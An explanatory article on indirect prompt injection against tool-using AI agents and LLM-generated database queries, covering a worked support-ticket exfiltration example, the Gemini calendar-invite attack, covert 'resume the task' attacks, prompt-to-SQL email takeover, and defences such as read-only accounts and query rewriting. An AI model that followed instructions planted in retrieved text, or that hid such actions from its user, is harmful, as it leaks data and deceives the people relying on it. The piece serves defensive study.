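# Unauthorised tool calls and database queries triggered by retrieved text, and the allowlists meant to stop them

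## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool or queries a graph database?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has finished a task. Most of these actions are tool calls, in which the model names a function and its arguments in a structured request and the surrounding software executes it. An agent can use tools to search files, query a database, send an email or issue a refund. It also has to read web pages, incoming messages, database records and the output of its last call as it works, and strangers write much of this text.

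Giving an agent access to tools and databases creates a security problem because someone who supplies text that the agent reads can sometimes make it call a function or run a database query that its user never asked for. This is usually called indirect prompt injection. Some defences try to detect the hostile text. Others restrict what the agent can do after reading it, through narrow permissions on its tools and database accounts, allowlists that block any call not listed, and programs that inspect a generated query before the database runs it.

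The number of tools that agents can use has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which take actions.

### A support assistant with three tools

In this invented example, a company keeps its support records in a graph database, with 10,000 Customer nodes and a Ticket node for every ticket those customers have filed. Support workers ask an assistant questions in plain English. The assistant has three tools: one searches ticket text, one queries the database, and one sends email. Anyone can file a ticket through a form on the company's website.

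Say a support worker asks whether ticket 4812 is still open. The company's own program, the host software, sends the model a request containing the question and a list of tool definitions. Each definition in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide has a name, a description of when and how to use the function, and a schema, which formally specifies the function's arguments and their types. The model never receives the code behind a tool, so these definitions are its only source of information about what it can request.

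The model can then answer directly or ask for a tool. Here it needs the database, so it returns something like this:

```
{"name": "run_cypher",
 "arguments": {"query": "MATCH (t:Ticket {id: 4812}) RETURN t.status"}}
```

Vendors format tool calls differently, but every call contains the tool's name and a set of arguments. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools that other people host, puts both inside a web request.

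Nothing has happened to the database yet. The host software finds the function named in the call, passes it the arguments and waits for the result. It then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's tool call and the result (for example, "open"). The model either writes its answer or proposes another call, in which case the host repeats the process. One question can take many rounds, and the model chooses each call taking into account everything earlier calls returned.

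### Who proposes and who acts

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The host software, not the model, has the database connection and password, and it uses them whenever it executes a call.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's decision to call a tool does not authorise the call, because the user who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request can be four separate parties. The host should therefore treat the model's output as one input to a decision about permission. A host that executes every well-formed call skips that decision. The database can't make up for the omission, because the support system's login is valid whether the query began with a worker's question or with a sentence in somebody's ticket.

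A defender can check a tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs, so it matters whose computer runs it. When the company runs its own tools, as in the support example, every call passes through the company's code first. Some vendors also run tools themselves. Anthropic runs web search and web fetching on its own servers, where the model may search, read and search again several times before the customer's application receives a response. That response shows the calls, but usually only after they have run.

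A person can also review a tool call before it runs. The specification of the Model Context Protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that the user be shown the call's inputs before it is sent. These are only recommendations, and the protocol doesn't require any particular way of involving the user, so a developer can build a compliant system in which nobody reviews the calls.

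### Property graphs, and enough Cypher to read three queries

A graph database stores things and the connections between them. Neo4j, the company behind one of the best-known products, uses a model called the property graph, and Neo4j's *Graph database concepts* sets out its four parts:

- Nodes stand for individual things, such as one customer or one ticket.
- Labels sort nodes into sets. A node can have several labels or none.
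- Relationships connect one node to another. Each has exactly one type and one direction.
- Properties are named values, such as an email address, on a node or a relationship.

In the support graph, each customer is a node with the label `Customer` and the properties `name` and `email`. Each ticket is a node with the label `Ticket` and properties for its number, status and text. A relationship of type `FILED` runs from the customer to the ticket.

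Cypher is the language for querying such a graph. Neo4j developed it and then opened it to others through the openCypher project. By the time *Formal Semantics of the Language Cypher* (2018) appeared, several other vendors, including SAP and Redis, had built it into their own databases. *VeriCypher* (2025) notes that Cypher's pattern syntax closely resembles GQL, the international standard for graph queries published in 2024. The following discussion of Cypher therefore applies to more than one company's product.

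Cypher's syntax resembles a drawing. Neo4j's *What is Cypher?* explains that round brackets stand for nodes and an arrow containing square brackets stands for a relationship. The pattern `(:Customer)-[:FILED]->(:Ticket)` describes any customer who has filed a ticket, together with that ticket. A query usually opens with `MATCH`, which finds every place in the graph that fits a pattern, and then states what to do with the matches.

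Query A reads the status of one ticket:

```
MATCH (t:Ticket {id: 4812})
RETURN t.status
```

The letter `t` is a temporary name for whatever the pattern finds. The condition in curly brackets limits the search to the ticket with that number. The query returns one value and does not change the graph.

Query B deletes every node:

```
MATCH (n)
DETACH DELETE n
```

The pattern `(n)` has no label or properties, so it matches every node in the database. `DETACH` deletes each node's relationships along with the node. It is needed because Neo4j does not allow a node to be deleted while it still has relationships, and every customer who has filed a ticket has at least one. Neo4j's *DELETE* page gives this command as the way to clear a small example graph, and adds that it suits small datasets better than large ones and leaves indexes and constraints in place. These limits would give the support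 company little protection, since a graph of 10,000 customers and their tickets is not large for a database.

Query C returns every customer's email address:

```
MATCH (c:Customer)
RETURN c.email
```

The read query changes nothing in the database and returns 10,000 rows. How much harm that does depends on where the rows go next. They first enter the model's context, the text it uses to choose its next action. The assistant also has an email tool, so it could then put the rows into an email. Surapani and colleagues list the combination of read permission and a tool that can transmit data among the threats an authorisation system must address.

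(Cypher has more dangerous features than these three queries use, including calls to stored procedures, which are programs that run on the database server.)

All three queries reach the host software in the same form, as a call to `run_cypher` with a single string argument, `query`. The tool's schema can require that string to be present, and all three calls satisfy it. Schemas can sometimes be much stricter. In OpenAI's weather example, the units argument accepts only Celsius or Fahrenheit, so a call with any other value is invalid. A developer can't list the acceptable values of `query` in the same way if the tool is meant to answer questions that nobody anticipated.

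### Why anyone lets a model write the query

In text-to-Cypher, a language model turns a question into a Cypher query (text-to-SQL is the equivalent for the tables of a conventional database). Its appeal is that it can answer questions nobody anticipated. It is one form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant material and gives it to the model before the model answers.

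Many retrieval systems look for passages that resemble the question. This works badly when the answer depends on how things are connected. Neo4j gives the example of asking which web services would fail if a particular power supply went down. A support worker might ask which customers have filed more than one ticket about the same fault this month. No single ticket contains the answer, but a query that follows the relationships can compute it. *CYGNET* (Tomczak, 2026) reports that a growing share of retrieval systems and enterprise search now relies on knowledge graphs, because their structure supplies facts that unstructured text can't and because they can change between queries without disrupting anything.

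The model needs information about the graph's contents to write a working query, so the pipeline in *Graphs RAG at Scale* (2026) gives it a full description of the schema: every node label, every property, the types of relationship that enter and leave each kind of node, and a sentence or two on what each label means. For the support assistant, this description shows that tickets have a status and that a `FILED` relationship leads from customers to tickets. It also shows that customers have email addresses, whether or not a question requires them. The model writes the query, the host runs it, and the rows come back as a tool result.

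Generated queries can go wrong even without an attack, and Tomczak distinguishes two kinds of failure. In the first, the query has a syntax error or names a label that doesn't exist, and the database rejects it. In the second, the query is valid Cypher and runs, but it doesn't express what the user wanted. If the support worker asked only about ticket 4812 and the assistant ran query B or query C, that would be a failure of the second kind, and the database would report success.

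Tomczak describes similar systems already running on production databases, in which one or more models construct, refine and execute graph queries in a loop. He also mentions a ready-made connector from Neo4j Labs that lets agents access a graph through the Model Context Protocol. The support assistant is invented, but its `run_cypher` tool is fairly ordinary.

### Instructions and data in one stream

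A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. It repeatedly predicts the next token from the sequence so far. The host software has to put everything the model should consider into that one sequence, including the worker's question and the tool results. According to OpenAI's guide, tool definitions go into the system message, the part of the input that holds the developer's standing instructions, and count towards the length of the input.

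Labels in the sequence mark which text came from the developer, which from the user and which from the model's own earlier output. But the labels are more text for the model to take into account, and some aren't where an outsider would expect. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the host returns a tool's result in a message whose role is "user". A tag inside the message identifies the result as the output of a particular call, which gives the model a clue about where it came from, but a stranger's ticket still arrives in the same kind of message as the support worker's request.

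In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He writes that a language model makes no distinction between data and instructions, because "there is only ever 'next token'". He contrasts this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database executes it. Developers can fix the underlying flaw by sending the query and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models. Vendors train models to give priority to real instructions, or mark which passages are data, but he thinks these methods impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever completely eliminate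 the problem. His argument is based on how the models work, and only testing can show how often an attack succeeds against a given model.

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, covers two situations:

- In direct prompt injection the attacker types the instructions into the system himself, for instance into a public chatbot.
- In indirect prompt injection the attacker plants instructions in text that the system will read later, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

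In David C's example of the indirect kind, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the application. The applicant has no access to that software, but the sentence reaches it when the recruiter asks it to read the CV.

The support assistant has the same vulnerability. A worker asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, and the search tool returns their text, including a paragraph addressed to the assistant with a request for the customer list. The model has two requests in its context, and only the worker's is legitimate. If the model follows the ticket's request, it will propose query C and then an email, and the host software will carry out both with the company's credentials. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

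### What the attacker can and cannot do

The attacker in this example can only write text that the agent will read. He can't alter the model, change what the support worker asked, or touch the host software, its tool definitions or its passwords. He has no database login and can't query the database directly. Queries B and C reach the database only if the model proposes them and the host executes them.

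Real systems also face other adversaries. Surapani and colleagues include users who exceed their authority, tool providers who misdescribe their tools, compromised sub-agents (helpers to which a main agent hands part of a task) and insiders who hand out credentials that are too broad. Leaving these out keeps the example simple and limits it to about the weakest possible attacker, someone who needs no skill or inside help to fill in a form on a public website.

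Under these assumptions, he still has time to guess which tools a support assistant is likely to have, and to file a second ticket if the first achieves nothing. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so he advises developers to log failed tool calls and respond to them, because a run of failures may be the first visible sign of an attack.

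## How can retrieved text cause a tool call the user never asked for?

Suppose an attacker files a ticket overnight that asks the support assistant to email him the customer list. The next morning might go like this:

1. A support worker asks the assistant to summarise the new tickets.
2. The model proposes a search. The host software runs it and returns the text of forty tickets, including the attacker's.
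3. The model proposes query C, which asks for every customer's email address.
4. The host runs the query with the company's database login, and 10,000 addresses enter the model's context.
5. The model proposes an email to the attacker containing the addresses.
6. The host sends it.
7. The model writes the summary, and the worker reads it.

The model's two bad proposals harm nobody by themselves. The addresses leave the database only when the host runs the query, and they leave the company only when the host sends the email. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, put the two events on separate lines of a short formal description of an agent:

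```
S(t)   = (T, A(1..t), O(1..t))
A(t+1) = π(S(t))
O(t+1) = Exec(C(t+1))
```

After t steps, the model's context S consists of the user's task T, the model's own actions A and the tool results O. The model, π, picks its next action based on all of S. The host then executes the tool calls C in that action (Exec), which produces the next result. The attacker controls part of one O and has no access to π or Exec.

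The same trick may work on one model and fail on another, because the model's training and the attacker's wording of the ticket both affect whether the model proposes the bad call. Ordinary code in the host controls whether the call is executed, and a developer can write that code to block it.

### The confused deputy

The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. That user had no permission to write to the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the company lost its billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused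 deputy because it held authority from one party, took directions from another, and had no way to indicate to the operating system which of them it was acting for.

In the support example, the host software corresponds to the compiler and the ticket to the file name. The database runs the query because the login is valid. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation because the software follows instructions in hostile text using the authority of the person who set the task.

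How much the attacker gains depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. An assistant that logs in as the individual worker has that worker's access. Many companies would find it simpler to give the assistant one shared login, which may let the ticket's author reach more of the database than the worker who triggered the attack could.

Surapani and colleagues propose keeping two records for every call, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where the content behind the call came from. One record isn't enough because an agent that handles email, for example, needs permission to read the inbox, but the messages in it may be hostile. Similarly, the worker authorised the assistant to read tickets, but nobody authorised it to follow instructions in them, and a host can only detect this if it knows where an instruction came from.

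### Routes to an unwanted call

The ticket attack is a case of cross-tool hijacking, because summarising tickets requires neither the database tool nor the email tool. Researchers have attacked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, in a similar way. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a demonstration in which text planted in calendar invitations or emails gave access to users' email, location and smart-home devices. Google responded with mitigations. *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reports that injection also works on Gemini through Android notifications, so an attack can use any channel that carries strangers' text to the agent.

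Within-tool hijacking is harder for a reviewer to notice than a cross-tool call, because the agent calls the tool that the task needs and the injection changes only one argument, such as the payee of a bank transfer. With a cross-tool call, a reviewer could ask why an agent that was told to write a summary is sending email.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) published a flaw in July 2026 that shows how an overlooked argument can defeat a restriction. The flaw was in a ready-made web-request tool for Strands Agents, AWS's open-source kit for building agents. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18394* (2026), operators could attach a credential to a list of approved hostnames, so that the tool would send it to those hosts only. But the tool also let the model choose a proxy, a server that relays the request. thenote.app's *CVE-2026-18394*, a summary of the bulletin, spells out the consequence: a crafted prompt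 could name a proxy belonging to the attacker, the hostname check would still pass, and the credential could leak. (Checks on individual arguments come up again with allowlists.)

A tool's own description can also contain instructions. Suppose the support company adds a translation tool hosted by an outside firm, and the tool's description requires every request to include the customer's email address and last three tickets. The model will probably comply because it relies on that description, which sits among the developer's standing instructions. The attacker in this case must supply the tool or be able to alter it.

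In a related case, researchers showed that a malicious plugin in a marketplace for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could bypass the human approval step by using hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points. It could then steal the user's files through indirect prompt injection. The Hacker News reported the case in a January 2026 round-up.

If an agent keeps notes between sessions, retrieved text can also cause a tool call in a later session. A ticket might lead the assistant to save a note that a certain outside address belongs to the company's auditors, who should receive a copy of every customer export. Weeks later, a different worker asks for an export and the assistant reads its note. The ticket is no longer in its context, so the instruction looks like something it learned through ordinary work, and it may send a copy to that address.

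Such stores have had security flaws of their own. AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-19111* (2026) that three Strands memory tools separated customers' memories by a single field, which the tools exposed as an argument for the model to fill in. AWS doesn't present this access flaw as a case of delayed instructions, but an injection that could change the field could presumably reach another customer's store, which would make it much easier to plant a note for that customer's agent.

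Harm can also build up over several steps that each look innocent when checked alone. Pillar Security found such a sequence in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, according to the same Hacker News round-up. Cursor implicitly trusted some commands built into the command line, including ones that change environment variables, the settings that other programs read when they start. An injection could use these commands to alter the settings quietly. When the user later approved a routine command, such as listing a project's branches, the altered settings would make it run the attacker's code. Surapani and colleagues say one of the main open gaps is the lack of limits on what a series of permitted calls can do together.

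### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed an attack on Gemini that used only ordinary calendar functions. To answer questions about a user's schedule, Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of the user's events. Miggo's *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* describes the attack from the invitation to the leak.

The researchers created an event, wrote instructions into its description field and sent the target an invitation. The target didn't necessarily have to accept it. Captain (2026) explains in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* that Google Calendar often adds invitations to the schedule as soon as they arrive, though users can change this setting.

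The planted event had no effect until the target asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether Saturday was free. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, including the planted one, and followed the instructions in it. It summarised the target's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, and created a new event with the summary in its description. It told the target only that the time was free. In many companies' calendar configurations, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary.

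The attacker had to wait for the target to ask the assistant about their calendar, so Miggo slightly overstates the attack when it says it works without any direct user interaction. Still, people who connect an assistant to their calendar tend to ask about it.

Calendar assistants routinely create events, and the instructions read like a request a user might make. Google already used a separate language model to detect malicious prompts, but the attack got past it. Miggo concludes that defenders can't rely on spotting suspicious strings and should track where instructions come from. Miggo sells security software, so it has an interest in conclusions like this. Its report demonstrates one working attack, which is enough to show that the detector could miss attacks, but doesn't give a success rate. Google confirmed the findings and fixed the problem, as SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled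 Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* also reported.

### Attacks the user never notices

The target of the calendar attack saw a normal answer. Lee and colleagues set out to measure how often that happens. They studied ReAct, a common agent design in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and the user sees only the final response.

The tests used AgentDojo, a simulated environment with fake users and tools, and paired legitimate tasks with attackers' goals in 949 combinations across banking, Slack, travel and office work. A successful attack counted as overt if the agent's final response revealed it, for instance by mentioning the attacker's account number, and as covert if it didn't. The attack success rate includes both kinds. GPT-4o classified attacks as overt or covert from the text of the response, and human reviewers who checked a sample largely agreed with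 its classifications.

In 2,087 successful runs of older attacks, the agent stopped right after carrying out the attacker's instruction in 71% of the overt cases, but returned to the user's task before finishing in 68% of the covert cases. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to a ReAct agent's tendency to summarise whatever it did last in its final response.

They then built an attack to exploit the pattern. It presents the planted instruction as a follow-up from the user and tells the agent to resume the original task afterwards. The table gives the attack's results as percentages of the 949 combinations, first with no defence and then with Task Shield, a program that checks, before each call runs, whether it serves the user's task.

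| Model | All successes, no defence | Covert, no defence | All successes, Task Shield | Covert, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.43 | 36.04 | 11.17 | 10.75 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 32.46 | 23.81 | 5.16 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.46 | 17.91 | 4.00 | 2.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 47.84 | 38.46 | 20.23 | 17.91 |

With no defence in place, the new attack's covert success rate was 4 to 12 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack, depending on the model. On LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older attack, ChatInject, succeeded in 32.14% of attempts, about as often as the new one, but only 2.63% of its attempts were both successful and covert. When the researchers added to ChatInject the instruction to resume the user's task, that figure rose to 26.34%.

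Task Shield sharply reduced successful attacks on every model, but the attacks that still succeeded were more likely to be covert. On Qwen3-235B, the percentages work out to 106 successful attacks, 102 of which left no sign in the response, so a company that relied on users to report odd behaviour would have learned of only four.

All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so the absolute rates are weak evidence about newer ones. The tests covered only single exchanges, and a user might notice an attack later in a longer conversation. The covert label applies only to the final response. In the Gemini case, the new event was visible in the target's own calendar. Even an overt attack becomes visible only after the call has run, when the money or data may already be gone, so the agent's tool-call log is a better place to look for attacks than its answers.

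### Tool calls that no model proposed

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of a company called Stealth, presented flaws in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel. The attacks described so far relied on a model proposing the tool call, but several of these flaws let an attacker run a tool without any model doing so. The host receives something that looks like a tool call and executes it, so these attacks don't depend on retrieved text influencing a model.

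The Hacker News (2026) set out what each flaw required:

| Software | What the attacker needed | What the software failed to check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a managed service for running agents | A valid login, and a request whose last message contained a tool call | Whether the model had produced that call | The service rejects tool calls that the caller supplies |
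| Google's Agent Development Kit, human-approval step | A way to insert or alter events in the agent's session history | Whether the approval matched a call on record | The kit compares the tool and its arguments with the original call |
| Google's Agent Development Kit, resumable mode | A way to submit user messages containing function calls | Who had written the function call | The kit rejects function calls in user messages |
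| Vercel's connectors for the coding agents Codex and OpenCode | Hostile code already running inside the agent's Linux sandbox during an active session | Whether the requesting process was the approved helper program | Each request must match a one-time authorisation from a real model turn |

The Amazon flaw, CVE-2026-18830, scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the damage could extend only to the tools an operator had configured. Google's approval flaw, CVE-2026-18236, scored 9.3. It is perhaps the most worrying of the four, because developers use the approval step for tools they consider too sensitive to run unattended, and an attacker could forge the approval. Vercel's two flaws scored 6.3 each, which reflects how much access an attacker needed beforehand.

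All three companies released fixes in July, but a similar path remains in the open-source Strands code. The Hacker News confirmed on 5 August that Strands' main branch still skipped the model whenever the latest message contained a tool call. A contributor proposed removing this shortcut in April, but the project closed the proposal in June without adopting it. According to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. In its documentation, AWS now advises developers to build the message history from their own application and never from input a caller can influence. Applications that do this aren't exposed. It is unclear from the public advisories whether anyone used the flaws against a live system before the fixes.

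Safety training, filters on the model's output, and system prompts telling the model to refuse suspicious requests have no effect if the model never runs. A defence that covers these cases has to sit where the host executes the call.

Vercel's one-time authorisation confirms that a model proposed a call, which stops forged calls but not injected ones. In the support example, the model proposed query C by following an instruction in a ticket, so the call would pass. Stopping injections requires a further check on whether the user's task justifies the call.

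### How common are injections in the wild?

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks described so far. To find out what real attackers are doing, Google's threat-intelligence staff searched Common Crawl, an archive of the public web that adds two to three billion pages a month, for well-known injection phrases. They had Gemini sort the matches, then reviewed the results by hand. Google published the work in April 2026. Much of what the staff first found was harmless text about prompt injection, such as research papers and security blogs.

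Most of the real injections were pranks, search-engine promotion, or attempts to steer AI summaries or keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data, and some told the reader's AI assistant to delete all the files on the machine. Google judged these crude and unlikely to work, and saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute count, so the growth could be from a very small base.

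For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Site operators had planted 81% of the injections on their own sites. Only 220 (1.8%) came from users posting comments and similar content, who are in the same position as an attacker who files a support ticket.

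Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates account for 95% of them. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. About 70% of the injections are in parts of a page that browsers don't display.

The same researchers tested such text in 5,200 trials with 13 models asked to summarise web pages. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, at 8%. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markup. Following an instruction to spoil a summary is a much smaller failure than emailing out a customer list, so these rates don't apply directly to agents with tools.

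Both studies probably undercount injections, partly because they began by searching for known phrases. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections openly try to override the model's task, which is about what a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would find. Such a search could easily have missed the text in Miggo's calendar invitation, which read like an ordinary request. Common Crawl also contains only public pages, while an attacker targeting a particular company would put the text in private support tickets, emails and calendar invitations.

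## How can retrieved text cause a database query the user never asked for?

An agent that answers questions from a database reads strangers' text whenever a query returns a column that strangers can fill in, such as the body of a support ticket. If the agent can then run another query, that text can influence what the query does. This closely resembles SQL injection, a well-understood flaw in web applications, but the standard fix for SQL injection doesn't work here.

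### Why parameters cure SQL injection but not this

Suppose the support company kept its tickets in a conventional SQL database and had an ordinary web page, with no language model behind it, where visitors could look up a ticket's status. A careless developer might build the query by joining a fixed piece of SQL to whatever the visitor typed:

```
"SELECT status FROM tickets WHERE id = " + typed_text
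```

A visitor who types 4812 gets the status of ticket 4812. If the visitor adds more SQL after the number, the database may run that too, because it receives a single string and parses all of it as code.

The cure that David C mentions, sending the query and the input separately, is called a parameterised query or prepared statement:

```
SELECT status FROM tickets WHERE id = $1
```

The database first receives this text and parses it into one table, one column and one condition. The typed text then arrives as the value of `$1`, which the database can only compare with ticket numbers.

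This works because the developer knows the query in advance and only the value varies. In text-to-SQL the developer doesn't know the query. Using the earlier notation, in which π is the model and S its context, the two cases are:

```
Fixed query:      q = T(v)
Generated query:  q = π(S)
```

In the first line, the developer writes the template T and the visitor supplies only the value v. In the second, the model writes the entire query from a context that holds the user's question, a description of the tables and every row the agent has read so far. There is no T for the database to parse ahead of time. A developer could require the model to put its values in parameters, but the model would still choose the command, the tables and the columns, and those are what an attacker wants to change. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, come to the same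 view: programs still need prepared statements when they insert users' values into a query, but these aren't enough when a model generates the query's structure. (Cypher has parameters too, with the same limitation.)

Parameterised queries don't keep the hostile text out of the database either. The form that files a ticket may well use one to save it, and the database will then store the attacker's paragraph exactly as he wrote it. That is correct behaviour, since the paragraph does nothing until a model reads it. Any query the model then writes is likely to be valid SQL, which a filter for stray quotation marks or broken syntax won't catch. The attacker doesn't need to know SQL, because he can write his request in English and let the model translate it.

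### The job-board experiment

In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025) say they were the first to study this problem, which they named prompt-to-SQL injection. They released a preprint in 2023 and presented the work under a new title at the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2025.

The researchers built a small job-board site with separate tables for users and job postings, and a chatbot that answered questions about both. The chatbot used LangChain, a library for connecting language models to other software, with a PostgreSQL database and a March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. An attacker could type into the chatbot or submit a job posting through an ordinary web form.

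LangChain offered two ready-made designs. In the simpler one, the SQL chain, LangChain sends the model a prompt with the table definitions, the user's question and an outline with spaces for the query, result and answer. LangChain stops the model after it writes the query, because the model would otherwise make up the result. LangChain then runs the query, adds the rows to the same prompt and has the model complete the answer. The chain runs exactly one query per question. In the other design, the SQL agent, the model can list the tables, run a query, read the rows and run further queries until it is ready to answer.

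A chain's model writes its only query before it reads any rows, so a poisoned row can distort the answer but can't cause a query, as long as the chatbot doesn't carry old results over into the next question. An agent's model writes its second query after reading the results of the first, so a poisoned row in those results can cause a query the user never asked for.

The researchers ran seven attacks 30 times each. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded.

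| Attack | Where the attacker put the text | Chain | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat | 100 | 100 |
| Change another user's record | Chat | 100 | 100 |
| Copy out the users table | Chat | 100 | 100 |
| Delete a table although the prompt forbids changes | Chat | 100 | 100 |
| Read another user's data although the prompt forbids it | Chat | 100 | 100 |
| Make the chatbot give another user a false answer | Job posting | 100 | 60 |
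| Change another user's email address | Job posting | Not possible | 100 |

For the first three, the researchers only had to ask the model, because LangChain's default prompt had no rule against changing data or reading other people's data.

Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt. One rule restricted the model to queries that read data and required it to refuse anything else. The model followed this rule when bluntly asked to ignore it and delete the users table, but not when the attacker's message also contained a fabricated record of the model having already obeyed the same request. Another rule limited users to their own rows. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query requiring the user number to be both 1 and 2, which returned nothing. But the model dropped the restriction when the attacker claimed to be user 2. The researchers knew of no way to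 write a prompt that is provably secure against every input. They also acknowledged that their rules were fairly simple and that a more elaborate prompt, with examples of hostile messages, might have held up better.

### Two attacks from inside a job posting

The last two attacks in the table are the indirect ones. In both, the attacker posts a job with instructions in its description and waits for somebody else to ask the chatbot about job postings.

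In the first, the description contains the claim that there are no jobs, formatted like the chatbot's final answer. Another user asks for the descriptions of the current postings. The model writes an appropriate query, the database returns every posting, and the model reports that there aren't any. This harms the user and the other employers, but the database runs only what the user asked for. With the agent, the attack worked in only 60% of runs. In the rest, the answer either left out the planted posting or listed it with the others.

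The second attack does cause an unwanted query. The planted description imitates the format of the agent's own working notes, so that the original question appears to have been dealt with already. It then poses a new question, which is to change a named user's email address to the attacker's, and tells the agent to go back to the original question afterwards and leave the planted posting out of its answer. When a user asked for the job descriptions, the agent did the following:

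1. It listed the tables.
2. It queried the job descriptions, which brought the planted text into its context.
3. It ran an `UPDATE` query that changed the victim's email address.
4. It queried the job descriptions again.
5. It answered with the two genuine postings.

The user who asked the question got a correct answer, but the victim's account was now registered to the attacker's address. On many sites, that is enough to reset the password and take over the account. The victim may never have used the chatbot. Lee and colleagues' covert attacks on newer models also rely on the model returning to the user's task.

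Pedro and colleagues repeated the attacks on six more models, two of which, Guanaco and Tulu, were too unreliable to run as agents. The email attack worked fully on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the address but then either mentioned it in the answer or repeated the `UPDATE` query indefinitely. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions, not to detecting the attack, so a more capable but equally susceptible model might have carried it out better. Among the models that could run as agents, GPT-4 was the only one on which they couldn't reproduce the email attack, although the other restricted attacks worked on it with more elaborate wording.

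All of these models are obsolete. The researchers also let the chatbot's database connection do anything to any table, so that the model would be the only safeguard. The success rates therefore measure how well a 2023 model protects a database by itself. They would be a poor estimate for an application whose developer had restricted the connection.

### Four defences and what they stopped

Pedro and colleagues also built four defences and tested them on a more realistic site. They added a chatbot to an existing open-source shop application and loaded it with 212,404 books and about two million reviews. In this test, the attacker's stored text was a product review.

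The first defence is a separate database account for the chatbot that can read tables but not change them. The rest of the site keeps its own connection with full permissions. If the model writes an `UPDATE` query, the database rejects it, whatever led the model to write it.

The second rewrites each query before it runs. A program finds every sensitive table in the model's query and replaces it with a smaller query that returns only the current user's rows. If user 5 gets the model to ask for every email address, the database receives something like this:

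```
SELECT email
FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS u
```

The inner query runs first and returns one row, so the outer query can return only user 5's own address. The developer has to specify which tables are sensitive and what condition applies to each.

The third defence loads the current user's data into the prompt before the conversation starts, which removes the need to query it. It suits a site that holds little about each user, because the data takes up space in the model's input and costs money on every request.

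The fourth is a second language model that inspects query results before the main model reads them. It has no database access and only reports whether the results seem to contain an injection. If it reports one, the software abandons the question.

| Defence | Chat attacks stopped | Stored-text attacks stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | All three that change data | Email change | Negligible |
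| Query rewriting | Both that read others' data | None | 1.87 ms on average |
| Preloaded data | Both that read others' data | None | 0.7 ms on average |
| Second model as guard | None | Both | 0.35 to 0.51 s |

Without the guard, the chatbot took between 1.6 and 5.2 seconds to answer the ten test questions, so the guard added between 8% and 20% to the response time. The other three delays are too small for a user to notice.

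Each entry shows only that the defence stopped the original attacks, because the researchers didn't rework them to get past the defences. This matters most for the guard, which is itself a language model reading the attacker's text. The researchers call it a partial mitigation for that reason, and they don't report how often it flagged harmless reviews. Abandoning the question also gives attackers a way to disrupt the site, since they could post a review that sets off the guard and leaves any question that retrieves it unanswered.

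Query rewriting has a less obvious weakness against stored text. It limits a query to the rows that the current user may see, which is enough when the current user is the attacker. In an indirect attack the current user is somebody else, often somebody with more access. A support worker at the invented company may be entitled to read all 10,000 customer records, in which case a rewritten version of the attacker's query would still return all of them. (Programs that reject a bad query instead of rewriting it have problems of their own, which come up later.)

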